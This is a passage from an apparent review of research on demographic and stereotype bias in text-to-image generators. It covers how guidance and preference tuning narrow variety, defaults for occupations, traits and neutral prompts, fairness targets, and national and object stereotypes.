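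The most likely explanation for the results of tests that used captions as prompts is that they averaged many different prompts together. Suppose ten captions mention a mechanic without giving a gender. Seven describe scenes that nearly always produce a man, and three describe scenes that nearly always produce a woman. Guidance makes each result more certain, but the mix stays at seven to three. If a single short prompt produced men 70% of the time, guidance could raise that to 97%. This would explain why Seshadri and colleagues found less amplification with the captions' own wording than with short test prompts, and why Rassin and colleagues found that objects generated from many LAION captions were about as varied as the training images.

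It can't explain the small average for short prompts, where each occupation had only one wording at a time. Part of the reason may be that there is a limit to how much the model can exaggerate an imbalance. If women make up 9% of the relevant training images after the captions are matched, the model can't exaggerate by more than 9 points. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average, since guidance can bring some occupations closer to an even split while pushing others further from it. Where guidance turned a majority into a minority, as in the third row of the table, Seshadri and colleagues would have left the occupation out of the average because its lean had reversed.

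The formula probably overstates the effect too, since it ignores variation within each group. All of these explanations are compatible with both findings, and the toy model supports their shared idea that a model can learn its data's proportions accurately and still distort them during sampling. Kim and colleagues point out that the original study used a single fixed guidance scale. A direct test would repeat the caption matching at several scales, including w = 1.

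### When a picture acquires a gender

Guidance acts from the first denoising step, when the image is almost entirely noise, so it can influence the attributes people notice, which seem to form early. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked these attributes in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, using prompts for a person of a given nationality. In one picture of an Iranian person, age and a beard took shape within three steps and gender at the seventh, and little changed after the twentieth. The analysis plots only four images, so it doesn't establish how common this pattern is.

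*Strike a POSE* (2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing pictures of men and women made from matching prompts. In most of the models tested, about 80% of the final difference in layout was present after the first 10–20% of generation steps, and the requested gender became recognisable at around the same time. In PixArt-Σ, another open model, gender became recognisable later.

The same study also changed which prompt guided the early steps. In one version, both pictures in a pair began with the prompt for the same gender and then continued with their own prompts, so one picture in each pair started with the wrong gender. Only 76% of all the pictures ended up with the requested gender, which means that roughly half of those that started with the wrong gender kept it, even though most of their steps followed the right prompt. When the early steps used the neutral prompt instead, the share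 of pictures with the requested gender fell by 9 to 11 percentage points, because the default person was often not of that gender.

A bias that forms early in generation doesn't necessarily form in the first steps. Rahman and colleagues found that pairs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images with almost identical gender scores 15 steps into a 50-step process could still end up with very different scores. However, CLIP produced these early scores from noisy, half-finished images, so they may have missed differences that the model had already determined. Roos and colleagues injected fresh noise at different stages of generating images of coloured digits. Noise at the very start or near the end made almost no difference to the bias, but noise in between did, so the colour in these simple images seems to have been settled somewhere in the middle of the noise range.

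### Features inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that represent these attributes. Most of this work concerns the U-Net, the denoising network in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and particularly its bottleneck, the middle layer where the image is most compressed. *Balancing Act* (2024) trained classifiers to predict gender from the bottleneck and used them to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a more even gender mix. It trained them on the model's own images because classifiers trained on celebrity photographs didn't work.

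Individual neurons in such a layer often respond to several unrelated things. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They measured how strongly each feature affected a classifier's estimate of gender, age or race, and kept the most influential ones.
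3. They turned those features up or down while the model was drawing, and counted the people in the results.

Shi and colleagues changed these features in Stable Diffusion and reduced the distance from an even gender mix across four occupations from 0.564 to 0.046. With two categories, that is like going from a 90:10 split to about 53:47. Age balance improved by a similar amount. Because they changed the features directly, the result is evidence that the features help cause the default rather than merely accompany it.

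Several features affect a person's apparent gender. Some correspond to short hair or a moustache, and one corresponds to a side-on pose. The pose feature also affects age, apparently because the pose is common in pictures of older men. Using this feature to change a person's apparent gender may therefore change the pose as well.

Race was harder to isolate. The same method reduced the distance from an even racial mix from 0.558 to only 0.401, while retraining the model reduced it to 0.198. The default for race can evidently be changed, but not easily through a few separate features in this one layer.

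### Newer models draw less variety

If guidance and the network's internal features were the whole story, models with similar designs should have similarly strong defaults. Instead, defaults have become stronger from one generation to the next. Rassin and colleagues scored twelve models on 405 combinations of an object and an attribute, such as the shape of a cookie, using 60,000 images per model. These are the normalised entropy scores, where 0 means that every image shows the same value:

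| Model | Across six prompts | Within one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| SDXL-LCM | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 |
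| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Even the most varied models often produced repetitive images. One value appeared at least 80% of the time in 39–56% of the combinations, depending on the model. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 and consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara.

Larger models produced less varied images (a correlation of −0.7 between size and diversity score), as did models that followed prompts better. Rassin and colleagues had no separate measure of how well models followed prompts, so they used the share of images that fitted none of the possible answers, usually because the requested object was missing. Models with more of these failures produced more varied images, with a correlation of 0.8.

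Rassin and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from twelve models that also differ in data and architecture. The table gives reason for caution about the effect of size, because Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, scored the same as the much larger FLUX.1-dev. The three DeepFloyd models are a closer comparison because they belong to one family, and the largest scored only 0.03 below the smallest. Each model also ran at its own default settings, so differences in guidance could explain some of the gaps in scores.

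In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) tested each model at many settings and measured how well the images matched the prompt, how realistic they looked and how much they varied. For each pair of these goals, they plotted the Pareto front, the set of results where improving on one goal means giving up some of the other. Raising the guidance scale generally improved the match to the prompt and reduced variety, with the biggest gains in matching between scales of about 1 and 3. Above 7.5, most models' images became no more realistic.

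No choice of settings let SDXL reach the variety possible with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, though SDXL matched prompts best. SDXL-Turbo, which was trained to imitate SDXL in fewer steps, produced even less variety. Astolfi and colleagues also tested everyday objects from six world regions, and found that newer models had smaller gaps between regions in how well images matched the prompt, but larger gaps in realism. They scored variety by how similar the images were overall, so these results don't show how the mix of people changed.

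Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen models at the same low guidance scale of 2, and newer models still covered a narrower range of images. Something other than the guidance setting must therefore contribute, possibly preference tuning.

### Preference tuning

Developers often train a model further to produce images that people like, for instance by rewarding it for high scores from a program that predicts human ratings. Astolfi and colleagues argue that this training does not reward variety. The reward depends on how attractive and accurate each image is on its own, so a model that produced the same excellent picture of a veterinarian for every user would receive no less reward.

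In a common version of this method, tuning multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its reward, much as guidance raises the probability of images that fit the prompt. If images of young women or light-skinned people get slightly higher ratings, the tuned model will produce them more often. If ratings are unrelated to the group of the person shown, the mix of groups should stay the same even as lighting and composition become more uniform. A general loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that demographic defaults have become stronger.

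The evidence that preference tuning caused the loss is indirect because it comes from comparing finished models. Neither Adamkiewicz and colleagues nor Astolfi and colleagues counted the people in one model's images before and after this tuning.

Rewards can also weaken a default. *HoloFair* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for demographic balance among the images from each prompt. The model's fairness score, which combines variety under neutral prompts with stability under prompts likely to trigger stereotypes, rose steadily during training to about 0.67, without a loss of visual quality.

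## Who appears when the prompt does not say

Suppose a model draws men in 80% of its pictures of workers. It might draw men 80% of the time for every occupation, so a user who asks for a few more pictures will soon see a woman. Or it might draw only men for 80% of occupations and only women for the rest, so asking again never changes the gender. The average is the same in both cases, so we need results for individual prompts to detect a rigid default, where every attempt produces the same kind of person.

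### Occupations

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 for a "photo portrait" of a worker in each of 146 occupations. They didn't want to assign a gender or ethnicity to people who don't exist, so they compared pictures with other pictures:

1. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined different words for gender and ethnicity.
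2. A program sorted these images into 24 clusters by visual similarity.
3. They matched each occupation picture to a cluster and checked which gender and ethnicity words had produced most of that cluster.

A single cluster, which came mostly from prompts for white men, took in 40% of the occupation pictures. Luccioni and colleagues then ranked the occupations by the share of women in the US workforce and divided them into fifths. The columns for the models give the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was a leading word:

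| Occupations | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce figures for the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but generated too few women for those in between. DALL·E 2 generated too few women in every group of occupations. In the occupations with the most Black workers, who made up 22% of the workforce, the clusters linked to the word "Black" contained about 16–17% of the Stable Diffusion images and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's. Each figure averages about 29 occupations, so the table shows the overall skew but not how consistently a model depicted the same kind of person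 for any one job.

For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) collected 50 pictures of people per prompt from DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, and three crowdworkers labelled each picture. Across 43 occupations, the share of women in the pictures correlated strongly with the share in US labour statistics (0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion). But the two shares were within 5 percentage points of each other for only eight occupations in DALL·E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion.

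Some of the racial defaults were nearly fixed. DALL·E 2 drew no Black workers in 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none in 37%. If a model drew Black workers even 10% of the time, a set of 50 pictures would include none only about once in 200 times.

Smaller samples can make a default look more rigid than it is. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer systems on five occupations, and in 15 of the 25 combinations every picture showed the same gender. SDXL Turbo and the autoregressive Grok-2 Image drew only men as chief executives, software engineers and athletes, and only women as nurses and teachers. But each combination had only ten pictures, and a model that draws men 80% of the time will produce ten men in a row about one time in nine. DALL·E 3 drew a mix of genders for every occupation, and 70% of its chief executives were women,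 which conflicts with OpenAI's own tests of the model.

A thousand images show who a model generates by default much more clearly than ten do. *GLEaN* (2026), a method of showing bias to the public by blending many generated faces into one, used more than 1,000 images for each of 40 descriptions. "A homeless person" was male in 95.8% of images and "an activist" in 56.7%. A set of ten images of homeless people would show only men about two thirds of the time, even though the model sometimes generates women.

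Newer models are not clearly more varied. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), the share of white people in occupation pictures rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The study also reports that gender bias fell on average but the gender split became more sensitive to phrasing, with the standard deviation in the share of men across five wordings of a prompt rising from 9.6 to 13.3 points. That rise is weak evidence of greater sensitivity because each wording had only 20 images. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points in a model that draws men and women equally often and about 7 points in one with a nine-to-one split, so a less biased model would look more sensitive even if phrasing had no effect.

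### Character traits

Pictures of an occupation can be compared with its workforce, but there are no statistics on the gender of sincere people, so Fraser and colleagues compared their portraits with stereotypes that psychologists had recorded in surveys. They used 16 pairs of opposite traits from a model of how people judge social groups. Six pairs concern power and status ("powerless" and "powerful"), four concern beliefs ("religious" and "science-oriented"), and six concern warmth ("unfriendly" and "friendly"). Each system made 12 pictures per word. If the systems had learned North American stereotypes, they should, for example, show powerful people more often as men and warm people more often as women.

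Midjourney's pictures matched both of these predictions. Stable Diffusion drew more men for the cold traits but showed no significant gender difference for power, and DALL·E 2 drew mostly men whatever the trait. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion tended to give lighter skin to people described with cold words such as "threatening", although the surveys of stereotypes predicted darker skin. In all three systems, "poor" tended to produce men with darker skin. OpenAI had already adjusted DALL·E 2 to diversify the people it drew for vague prompts, so some of the differences between the systems may come from product decisions. Fraser and colleagues call the findings preliminary, and 12 pictures are too few to show that the default for any single word is rigid.

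Naik and Nushi provide stronger evidence, with 50 pictures per trait. DALL·E 2 drew only men for "intelligent", "rational" and "strong-minded". Women appeared at least as often as men for only a few traits, including "warm", "affectionate" and "sensitive".

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "ignorance" when a model draws mostly men for every trait, and "discrimination" when it draws men as powerful and women as powerless. Its benchmark of 47,040 prompts, built partly to separate the two, covers 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics and 11 kinds of social relationship. For a pair such as "rich" and "poor", it compares each group's share of the pictures with its share in a reference population. If white people are too common in both sets, the pair counts towards ignorance. If they are too common among the rich and too rare among the poor, it counts towards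 discrimination. The score starts at 0.5 and moves up for discrimination or down for ignorance, with larger deviations counting for more.

Luo and colleagues tested eight open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade, and all scored between 0.62 and 0.66, on the side of discrimination. They conclude that a shortage of pictures of minorities can't be the whole cause, since a shortage should make those groups rare under both "rich" and "poor". That seems right, but the score doesn't measure how much of the association comes from the training data, and classifier-free guidance could widen a small learned difference between the two words.

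The general bias score is calculated by adding one to the cosine similarity between the generated mix and the reference mix, then halving the result. A model that drew only men would therefore score 85 out of 100 against an even split of men and women. The eight models scored between 82 and 89, so their pictures could still be very lopsided. The raw percentages are easier to interpret. For "an attractive person", the five models in the example drew women 65–90% of the time, white people 79–100% of the time and young people at least 99% of the time.

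### A plain "person"

Early systems had clear defaults even when the prompt named no job or trait, and these defaults differed between systems. In Naik and Nushi's test of the word "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men and 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. In both systems, at least 70% of the people were white. Fraser and colleagues found the same gender leanings in these two systems, and that Midjourney also showed more women.

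Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, repeated the exercise with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026. He treated both as black boxes and made no assumption about whether they use diffusion. Whereas the neutral prompts of Dai and colleagues describe scenes with a known stereotype, his four prompts contain nothing but a general word for a human being and "photorealistic". Each system made 400 pictures per prompt, and face-analysis software labelled them:

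| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between prompts. It drew men almost every time for "a human being", less consistently for "a person", and mostly women for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women for every prompt, and almost only women for two of them.

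Race varied much less. The software classified 96.9% of the people from GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9% of those from Gemini as white, and it classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. The labels probably miss some variation, because Gemini's people had a wider range of measured skin tones than GPT's. Balestrio suggests that some of this range comes from blusher and other make-up on the women.

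Attractiveness is another trait that few prompts specify. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, with prompts that didn't mention looks. American adults rated a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. All 23 generators with enough ratings produced people rated more attractive than those in ordinary photographs, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. In a follow-up experiment, people who had seen generated faces chosen for their high ratings recommended 72.5% of real job candidates for interview, while people who had seen only real faces recommended 77.4% of the same candidates. Most of the audit's prompts named a sex and an ethnic or national group, so it provides little evidence about who appears when prompts omit those details.

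### One person or several

The most detailed figures from a company are in OpenAI's March 2025 addendum, which compares the autoregressive 4o image generation with DALL·E 3. The prompts described either individuals, such as "a doctor", or groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and also counted the prompts that ever produced more than one gender or race:

| | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
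|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

The third row shows how rigid the defaults for individuals were. If 4o had drawn a man 79% of the time for every prompt, 99% of the prompts would have produced both genders within 20 attempts, but only 46% did. For the other 54%, all 20 pictures showed the same gender, so the 79% average combines many rigid defaults with some flexible ones. 4o's defaults for race were less rigid, with 15% of prompts producing a single race throughout. Black people made up 19% of the individuals 4o drew and 0% of those DALL·E 3 drew.

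OpenAI doesn't explain why groups were so much more mixed. Part of the reason may be that with more people per picture, a second gender or race is more likely to appear somewhere in the set. If a prompt produces a man 95% of the time, 20 single portraits will all show men 36% of the time, but 20 pictures of three people will show only men 5% of the time, assuming each person's gender is independent. Having more people doesn't change the expected share of men, though, so it can't explain why that share fell from 79% to 56% in 4o's pictures.

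A plausible explanation for that fall is that a model draws all the people in a picture together. Separate portraits are independent, so each can show the most typical construction worker. In a group picture, each figure depends on the others, and the model has learned from photographs of teams, families and crowds, many of which include both men and women. The white share in 4o's pictures hardly changed, which fits this explanation if such photographs mix genders more often than races. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. OpenAI may also have asked for different occupations in the two sets of prompts, which alone could shift the averages.

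These figures are for a system that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the later one for version 2.5 has demographic tables.

### What a fair default would be

Which of the early systems looks fairer depends on whether they are compared with an even split between men and women or with the real workforce. In the occupations with the most women, Stable Diffusion 1.4's output is 83% women, close to the workforce's 87%, while DALL·E 2's is 56%, close to an even split.

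The best argument for equal shares is that the workforce reflects past and present discrimination. A picture of "a doctor" suggests who can be a doctor, so a model that copies today's proportions helps to preserve them. Equal shares also need no labour statistics, so they can be used for prompts about traits and for countries with poor data. But the shares depend on which categories are used. Each racial group gets 25% if there are four and about 14% if there are seven, and neither mix resembles any particular country. Some prompts also imply who should appear. OpenAI checks that images of "the founding fathers" match the historical record, and reports that 4o matched expectations on 97% of such tests, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

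People who prefer real-world figures can reply that if viewers take generated images as typical, an evenly split set of construction workers would hide how few women work in construction. Labour statistics also provide a minimum test, since a model that is more lopsided than the world it depicts is hard to defend. Naik and Nushi use them in this limited way, saying that matching the statistics shows only that a model isn't making the bias worse, not that it is fair. Luo and colleagues likewise call their mixture of US labour data and world population figures "practical proxies rather than universal fairness targets".

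A further problem is whose workforce that mixture should reflect. A teacher in Nigeria who asks for "a doctor" has little use for the proportions of the American workforce. OpenAI says it eventually wants vague prompts to produce results that are more "localized" to the user. This would make the pictures more useful to people poorly served by a single global default. But a user's location is a poor guide to the picture's audience, and favoring a local majority can exclude local minorities just as favoring a global one does.

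Models would also need to represent places better. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures with US census data, using prompts that mentioned a surname, a place or a job. For the two models closest to the census data, FLUX Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, about 31% of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match it, and the gap was widest for prompts that mentioned a place. Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their share in the census data was above 5%.

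OpenAI aims for "a relevant range of possibilities" that isn't limited to the most common group, and states that its data does not imply a single "correct" or ideal balance. This standard leaves open how often each group should appear, but it rules out most defaults that almost always show the same group, and the other standards largely agree on those cases. In the middle fifth of Luccioni and colleagues' occupations, women make up 47% of the workforce but only 6% of DALL·E 2's images. That is far too low whether the target is half, the American workforce, or the workforce of almost any country where women do these jobs in similar numbers. The choice of standard matters most for jobs such as nursing and construction, where most workers are of one gender.

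## The settings, objects and roles given to a named group

A prompt that names a group leaves almost everything around the people in the picture unspecified. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion for photos of a man of a given nationality with his car. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. The prompts didn't describe the cars, so the difference came from the word for the man's nationality. Naming a group can also affect the background, the other people in the picture and what everyone is doing.

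Most of the evidence from Bianchi and colleagues is qualitative. For each of these prompts, they show two randomly chosen images and interpret them using research in psychology and sociology. They say they chose this approach because nobody yet had a good theory of how these models behave, and because vivid examples make people act on a risk more readily than statistics do. The first is a sound reason for an exploratory study, but two images can't show whether the Ethiopian's car is run-down in 60% of pictures or in nearly all of them.

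For each household object it tested, one study generated 100 images from a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a front door", and more from prompts that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa". CLIP then matched each plain-prompt image to the continent whose images it most resembled. North America was the closest match for 99% of front doors, 96% of kitchens and 100% of backyards. Europe was not among the options, so "Western" may describe this default better than "American".

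More careful prompts didn't fix the problem. Stable Diffusion still drew a simple hut or broken structure for "an African man and his fancy house", and did much the same for "his mansion". When the prompt described the man as wealthy, the model drew him in a suit but with the same kind of house. Bianchi and colleagues note that a Google image search for an African man and his mansion found suitable photographs.

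OpenAI's DALL·E had safeguards, including a rebalanced training set, and its pictures of occupations showed a range of skin tones. It still drew a more worn-down house next to an African man than next to an American man. When one prompt put both men beside a house, the house was in good condition. Bianchi and colleagues suggest the developers had dealt with bias in occupations because computer scientists had studied it most. These examples all came from the first page of DALL·E's results, so the failures were easy to find, but their frequency is unknown.

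A similar contrast appears in newer products. For *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov gave 55 short prompts to five popular image generators in May 2024 and collected about 700 pictures. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI produced a brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it produced a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. All five tools showed a similarly marked difference. Leaver and Srdarov repeated the two prompts on ChatGPT in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, and again got a suburban brick house and a hut, though they generated only one picture for each prompt.

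### Counting national stereotypes

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, counted such details in pictures of people of 135 nationalities. They started from SeeGULL, an existing list of stereotypes about national groups, and kept the 385 attributes that every annotator agreed a picture could show, such as "sombrero" or "poor". They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 pictures of a person of each nationality. For each picture, annotators marked the attributes they could see from a list of the stereotypes for that nationality and an equal number of random attributes that were not among them.

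On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones. For Nigerians, the ratio was 27. About half the pictures of Bangladeshis contained signs of poverty. But a high ratio doesn't always mean the pictures are offensive. The pictures of Danes and Swedes contained some stereotypical attributes and none of the random ones, yet they were among the least offensive according to SeeGULL's ratings. Pictures of people from Africa, South America and Southeast Asia were more offensive, because the stereotypes about them often involve poverty or hunger.

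In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues measured what they call "stereotypical pull". They compared pictures of "a Bangladeshi person" with pictures of "a poor Bangladeshi person" (the stereotype) and "a rich Bangladeshi person" (the contrast), and did the same for other nationalities and attributes. In 121 of the 135 groups, the default pictures, made without an added attribute, were more similar to the stereotypical set, as measured by CLIP. All three sets looked much alike for Bangladeshis, so adding "rich" changed little, whereas pictures of rich and poor Swiss people were clearly different.

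The list of stereotypes also includes ordinary descriptions of appearance, such as dark skin for Sudanese people, so even a model that drew Sudanese people accurately would show some "pull". The failure to draw a visibly rich Bangladeshi is stronger evidence of a problem, because the prompt specified one.

### Cars for men and laptops for women

A group can influence the look of an object even when nobody is in the picture. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, measured this with a method called SODA, for Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit:

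1. They wrote a base prompt for an object ("car, one product only, no people") and nine versions that added a group, such as "car for women". The groups covered three age ranges, two genders and four ethnicities.
2. Five models made 20 images from each prompt. With eight objects, including laptops, sofas and teddy bears, this came to 8,000 images.
3. GPT-4o looked at a sample of each model's pictures of an object, without knowing the groups, and listed four features that varied, such as a car's body type. Choi and colleagues added four fixed features, including colour, and GPT-4o labelled all eight in every image.
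4. Three scores summarised the labels.

One of the researchers, who had not worked on the labelling, checked 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them.

Two of the scores use Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, which is 0 when two sets of images have the same mix of values and 1 when they have no value in common. The first score compares a group g with the base prompt, averaging over the set of features A:

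BDS(g) = (1/|A|) Σₐ JS(P_base, P_g)

Here P_base and P_g are the shares of each value of feature a. If the base prompt gave equal numbers of sedans and hatchbacks and "for women" gave only hatchbacks, body type would contribute 0.31. The second score, CDS, averages the same divergence over pairs of groups, such as men and women. The third, VAC, is one minus normalised entropy, so it equals 1 when all 20 images have the same value.

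Adding "for elderly" changed the objects most (an average BDS of 0.302), followed by "for women" (0.295). "For middle-aged" and "for White people" changed them least, at 0.222 and 0.234. Choi and colleagues conclude that a supposedly neutral car or sofa most resembles one designed for middle-aged or white people, although in Qwen-Image and SDXL the closest match was the version for men. The gaps between groups are small compared with the noise, since two sets of 20 images differ somewhat by chance. SDXL's average scores were around 0.2, but only 18 of its 72 comparisons with the base prompt were statistically significant at the 1% level. For GPT Image-1, 70 of 72 were significant, which is much clearer evidence that naming a group changes the objects.

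Some differences between groups were extreme. Car body type scored 1.0 for gender. Cars for men were mostly sedans, and cars for women were compact models or hatchbacks. That score comes from GPT Image-1 alone, because the list of features differed between models. A similar feature, listed for three of the other models, scored 0.602. Choi and colleagues measured colour for every model and object, and it scored 0.730 for gender, 0.638 for ethnicity and 0.445 for age. Flux 2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold, and GPT Image-1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown.

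Choi and colleagues report 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 images had the same value for a feature. These may not all reflect stereotypes. The percentage implies a total of 3,200 cases (five models × eight objects × ten prompts × eight features), so the count seems to include the base prompts, and features that may be uniform for every group, such as whether there is text in the background. A more informative count is the 109 cases in which one value dominated the base images and a different one dominated the group's images. For example, toasters were mostly silver in the base images but mostly light pink in the images for women.

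Some of these changes may be misreadings of the prompt. Qwen-Image drew white cars "for White people" and black backpacks "for Black people", perhaps because it applied the colour word to the object instead of the people. That error would need a different fix from a learned association between groups and what they buy.

### Asking for fewer stereotypes

Choi and colleagues also tested whether users could correct the problem by adding a phrase to the prompt. They used three of the models and the cases with the largest differences between groups, and looked at cars and sofas. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" reduced the difference between groups by 30.9% on average. Its effect on variety within each group depended on the model:

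| Model | Difference between groups (CDS) | Uniformity within a group (VAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

Only Flux 2 Pro improved on both measures. In GPT Image-1, the cars for men and the cars for women became more like each other and more uniform, so one fixed design replaced two. Comparing only the averages for men and women would have made this look like a success. The paper's abstract describes a collapse in variety, but this is too strong as a general claim because the average rise in uniformity across the three models was not statistically significant.

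Asking for "a wide range of styles" helped less, reducing the difference between groups by 11.6%. Writing "designed for women" instead of "for women" reduced it by 10.6%, though the new wording didn't ask for variety. A modest improvement after adding a diversity instruction may therefore have little to do with what the instruction means.

### Backgrounds, bystanders and props

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card gives several examples of spillover. In the concert scene described earlier, "Asian" changed the violinist as well as the guitarist, but "African" did not. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The fact that people photographed together often share an ethnicity might account for some resemblance between the musicians, but not for this difference, since it would apply to "African" as well.

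Another pair of prompts describes an elderly man with tan skin reading a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" changed both his ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. OpenAI presents this as a difficulty with grounding, since a word that ChatGPT adds to specify a person can change a place the user never mentioned.

OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 often showed blindness and deafness literally, with something covering the person's eyes or ears. The prompts included a deaf painter in a studio and a blind runner training with a guide. Covered ears are a poor way to show deafness because they suggest that the person is blocking out sound. But a picture has few ways to show that a painter is deaf, and a user who mentions it may want it to be visible.

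Specifying a setting doesn't necessarily remove the clothes and tools associated with a role. *ContextBias* (2026) tested 92 professional roles in 66,240 images from four models, with each role shown in an unspecified, related or unrelated setting. Characteristic clothes and tools remained very common even in unrelated settings, as did demographic cues. The combination of attributes for each role became slightly more concentrated when the setting changed. A chef outside a kitchen may well need a white hat to be recognisable, but doesn't need to be of a particular gender or skin colour.

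### Who helps and who needs help

When a picture contains several people, the model also assigns their roles. Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", and the visibly disabled people in the images seemed to be listening to someone else. With "blonde" in place of "disabled", the woman led the meeting. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* describes a similar experiment by the researcher Arsenii Alenichev, who asked Midjourney for Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children. Midjourney didn't produce the scene until he wrote a more complex prompt, and further versions then drifted towards whiteness. Open-ended prompts can also produce stereotyped roles for whole populations. The University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* reports that when a researcher asked OpenAI's Sora for scenes from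 New Zealand's past, Māori appeared as peripheral figures and Captain Cook as a calm civiliser.

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied roles in images of six emergencies, including a drowning, an apartment fire and a fall on a subway platform. Each prompt asked for the visible reaction of a nearby person. Some prompts gave no other details about this bystander, and others specified gender, age or a regional origin such as East Asian. None mentioned helping. Seven text-to-image models produced 4,200 emergency images, plus 1,050 of matching scenes without an emergency. Three AI models labelled the person in crisis and the nearest bystander by majority vote, and their behaviour labels matched those of human annotators in 88.2% of cases.

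When the prompt didn't describe the bystander, the roles went to these people:

| | Person in crisis | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 85.7% | 69.0% |
| Young | 35.1% | 37.3% |
| Middle-aged | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| Older | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Dark skin | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Groups were represented less equally in pictures of emergencies, where each group's share differed from an equal share by an average of 22.1 percentage points, compared with 13.8 in the matching non-emergency scenes. Equal shares are a questionable standard here, since real accidents don't affect everyone equally. But that doesn't justify showing so few older people in emergencies, because two of the six emergencies are falls, which are a greater risk for older people.

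Tang and colleagues compared behaviour using the prompts that described the bystander. They counted a bystander as helping only if the picture showed a clear action, such as reaching for the victim or making a phone call. Men helped in 61.5% of pictures and women in 55.6%, and the difference was largest for physical intervention. Older people helped more often than any other age group (64.9%), although in the paper's text Tang and colleagues write that middle-aged people helped most. People with dark skin helped in 66.9% of pictures, slightly more often than others.

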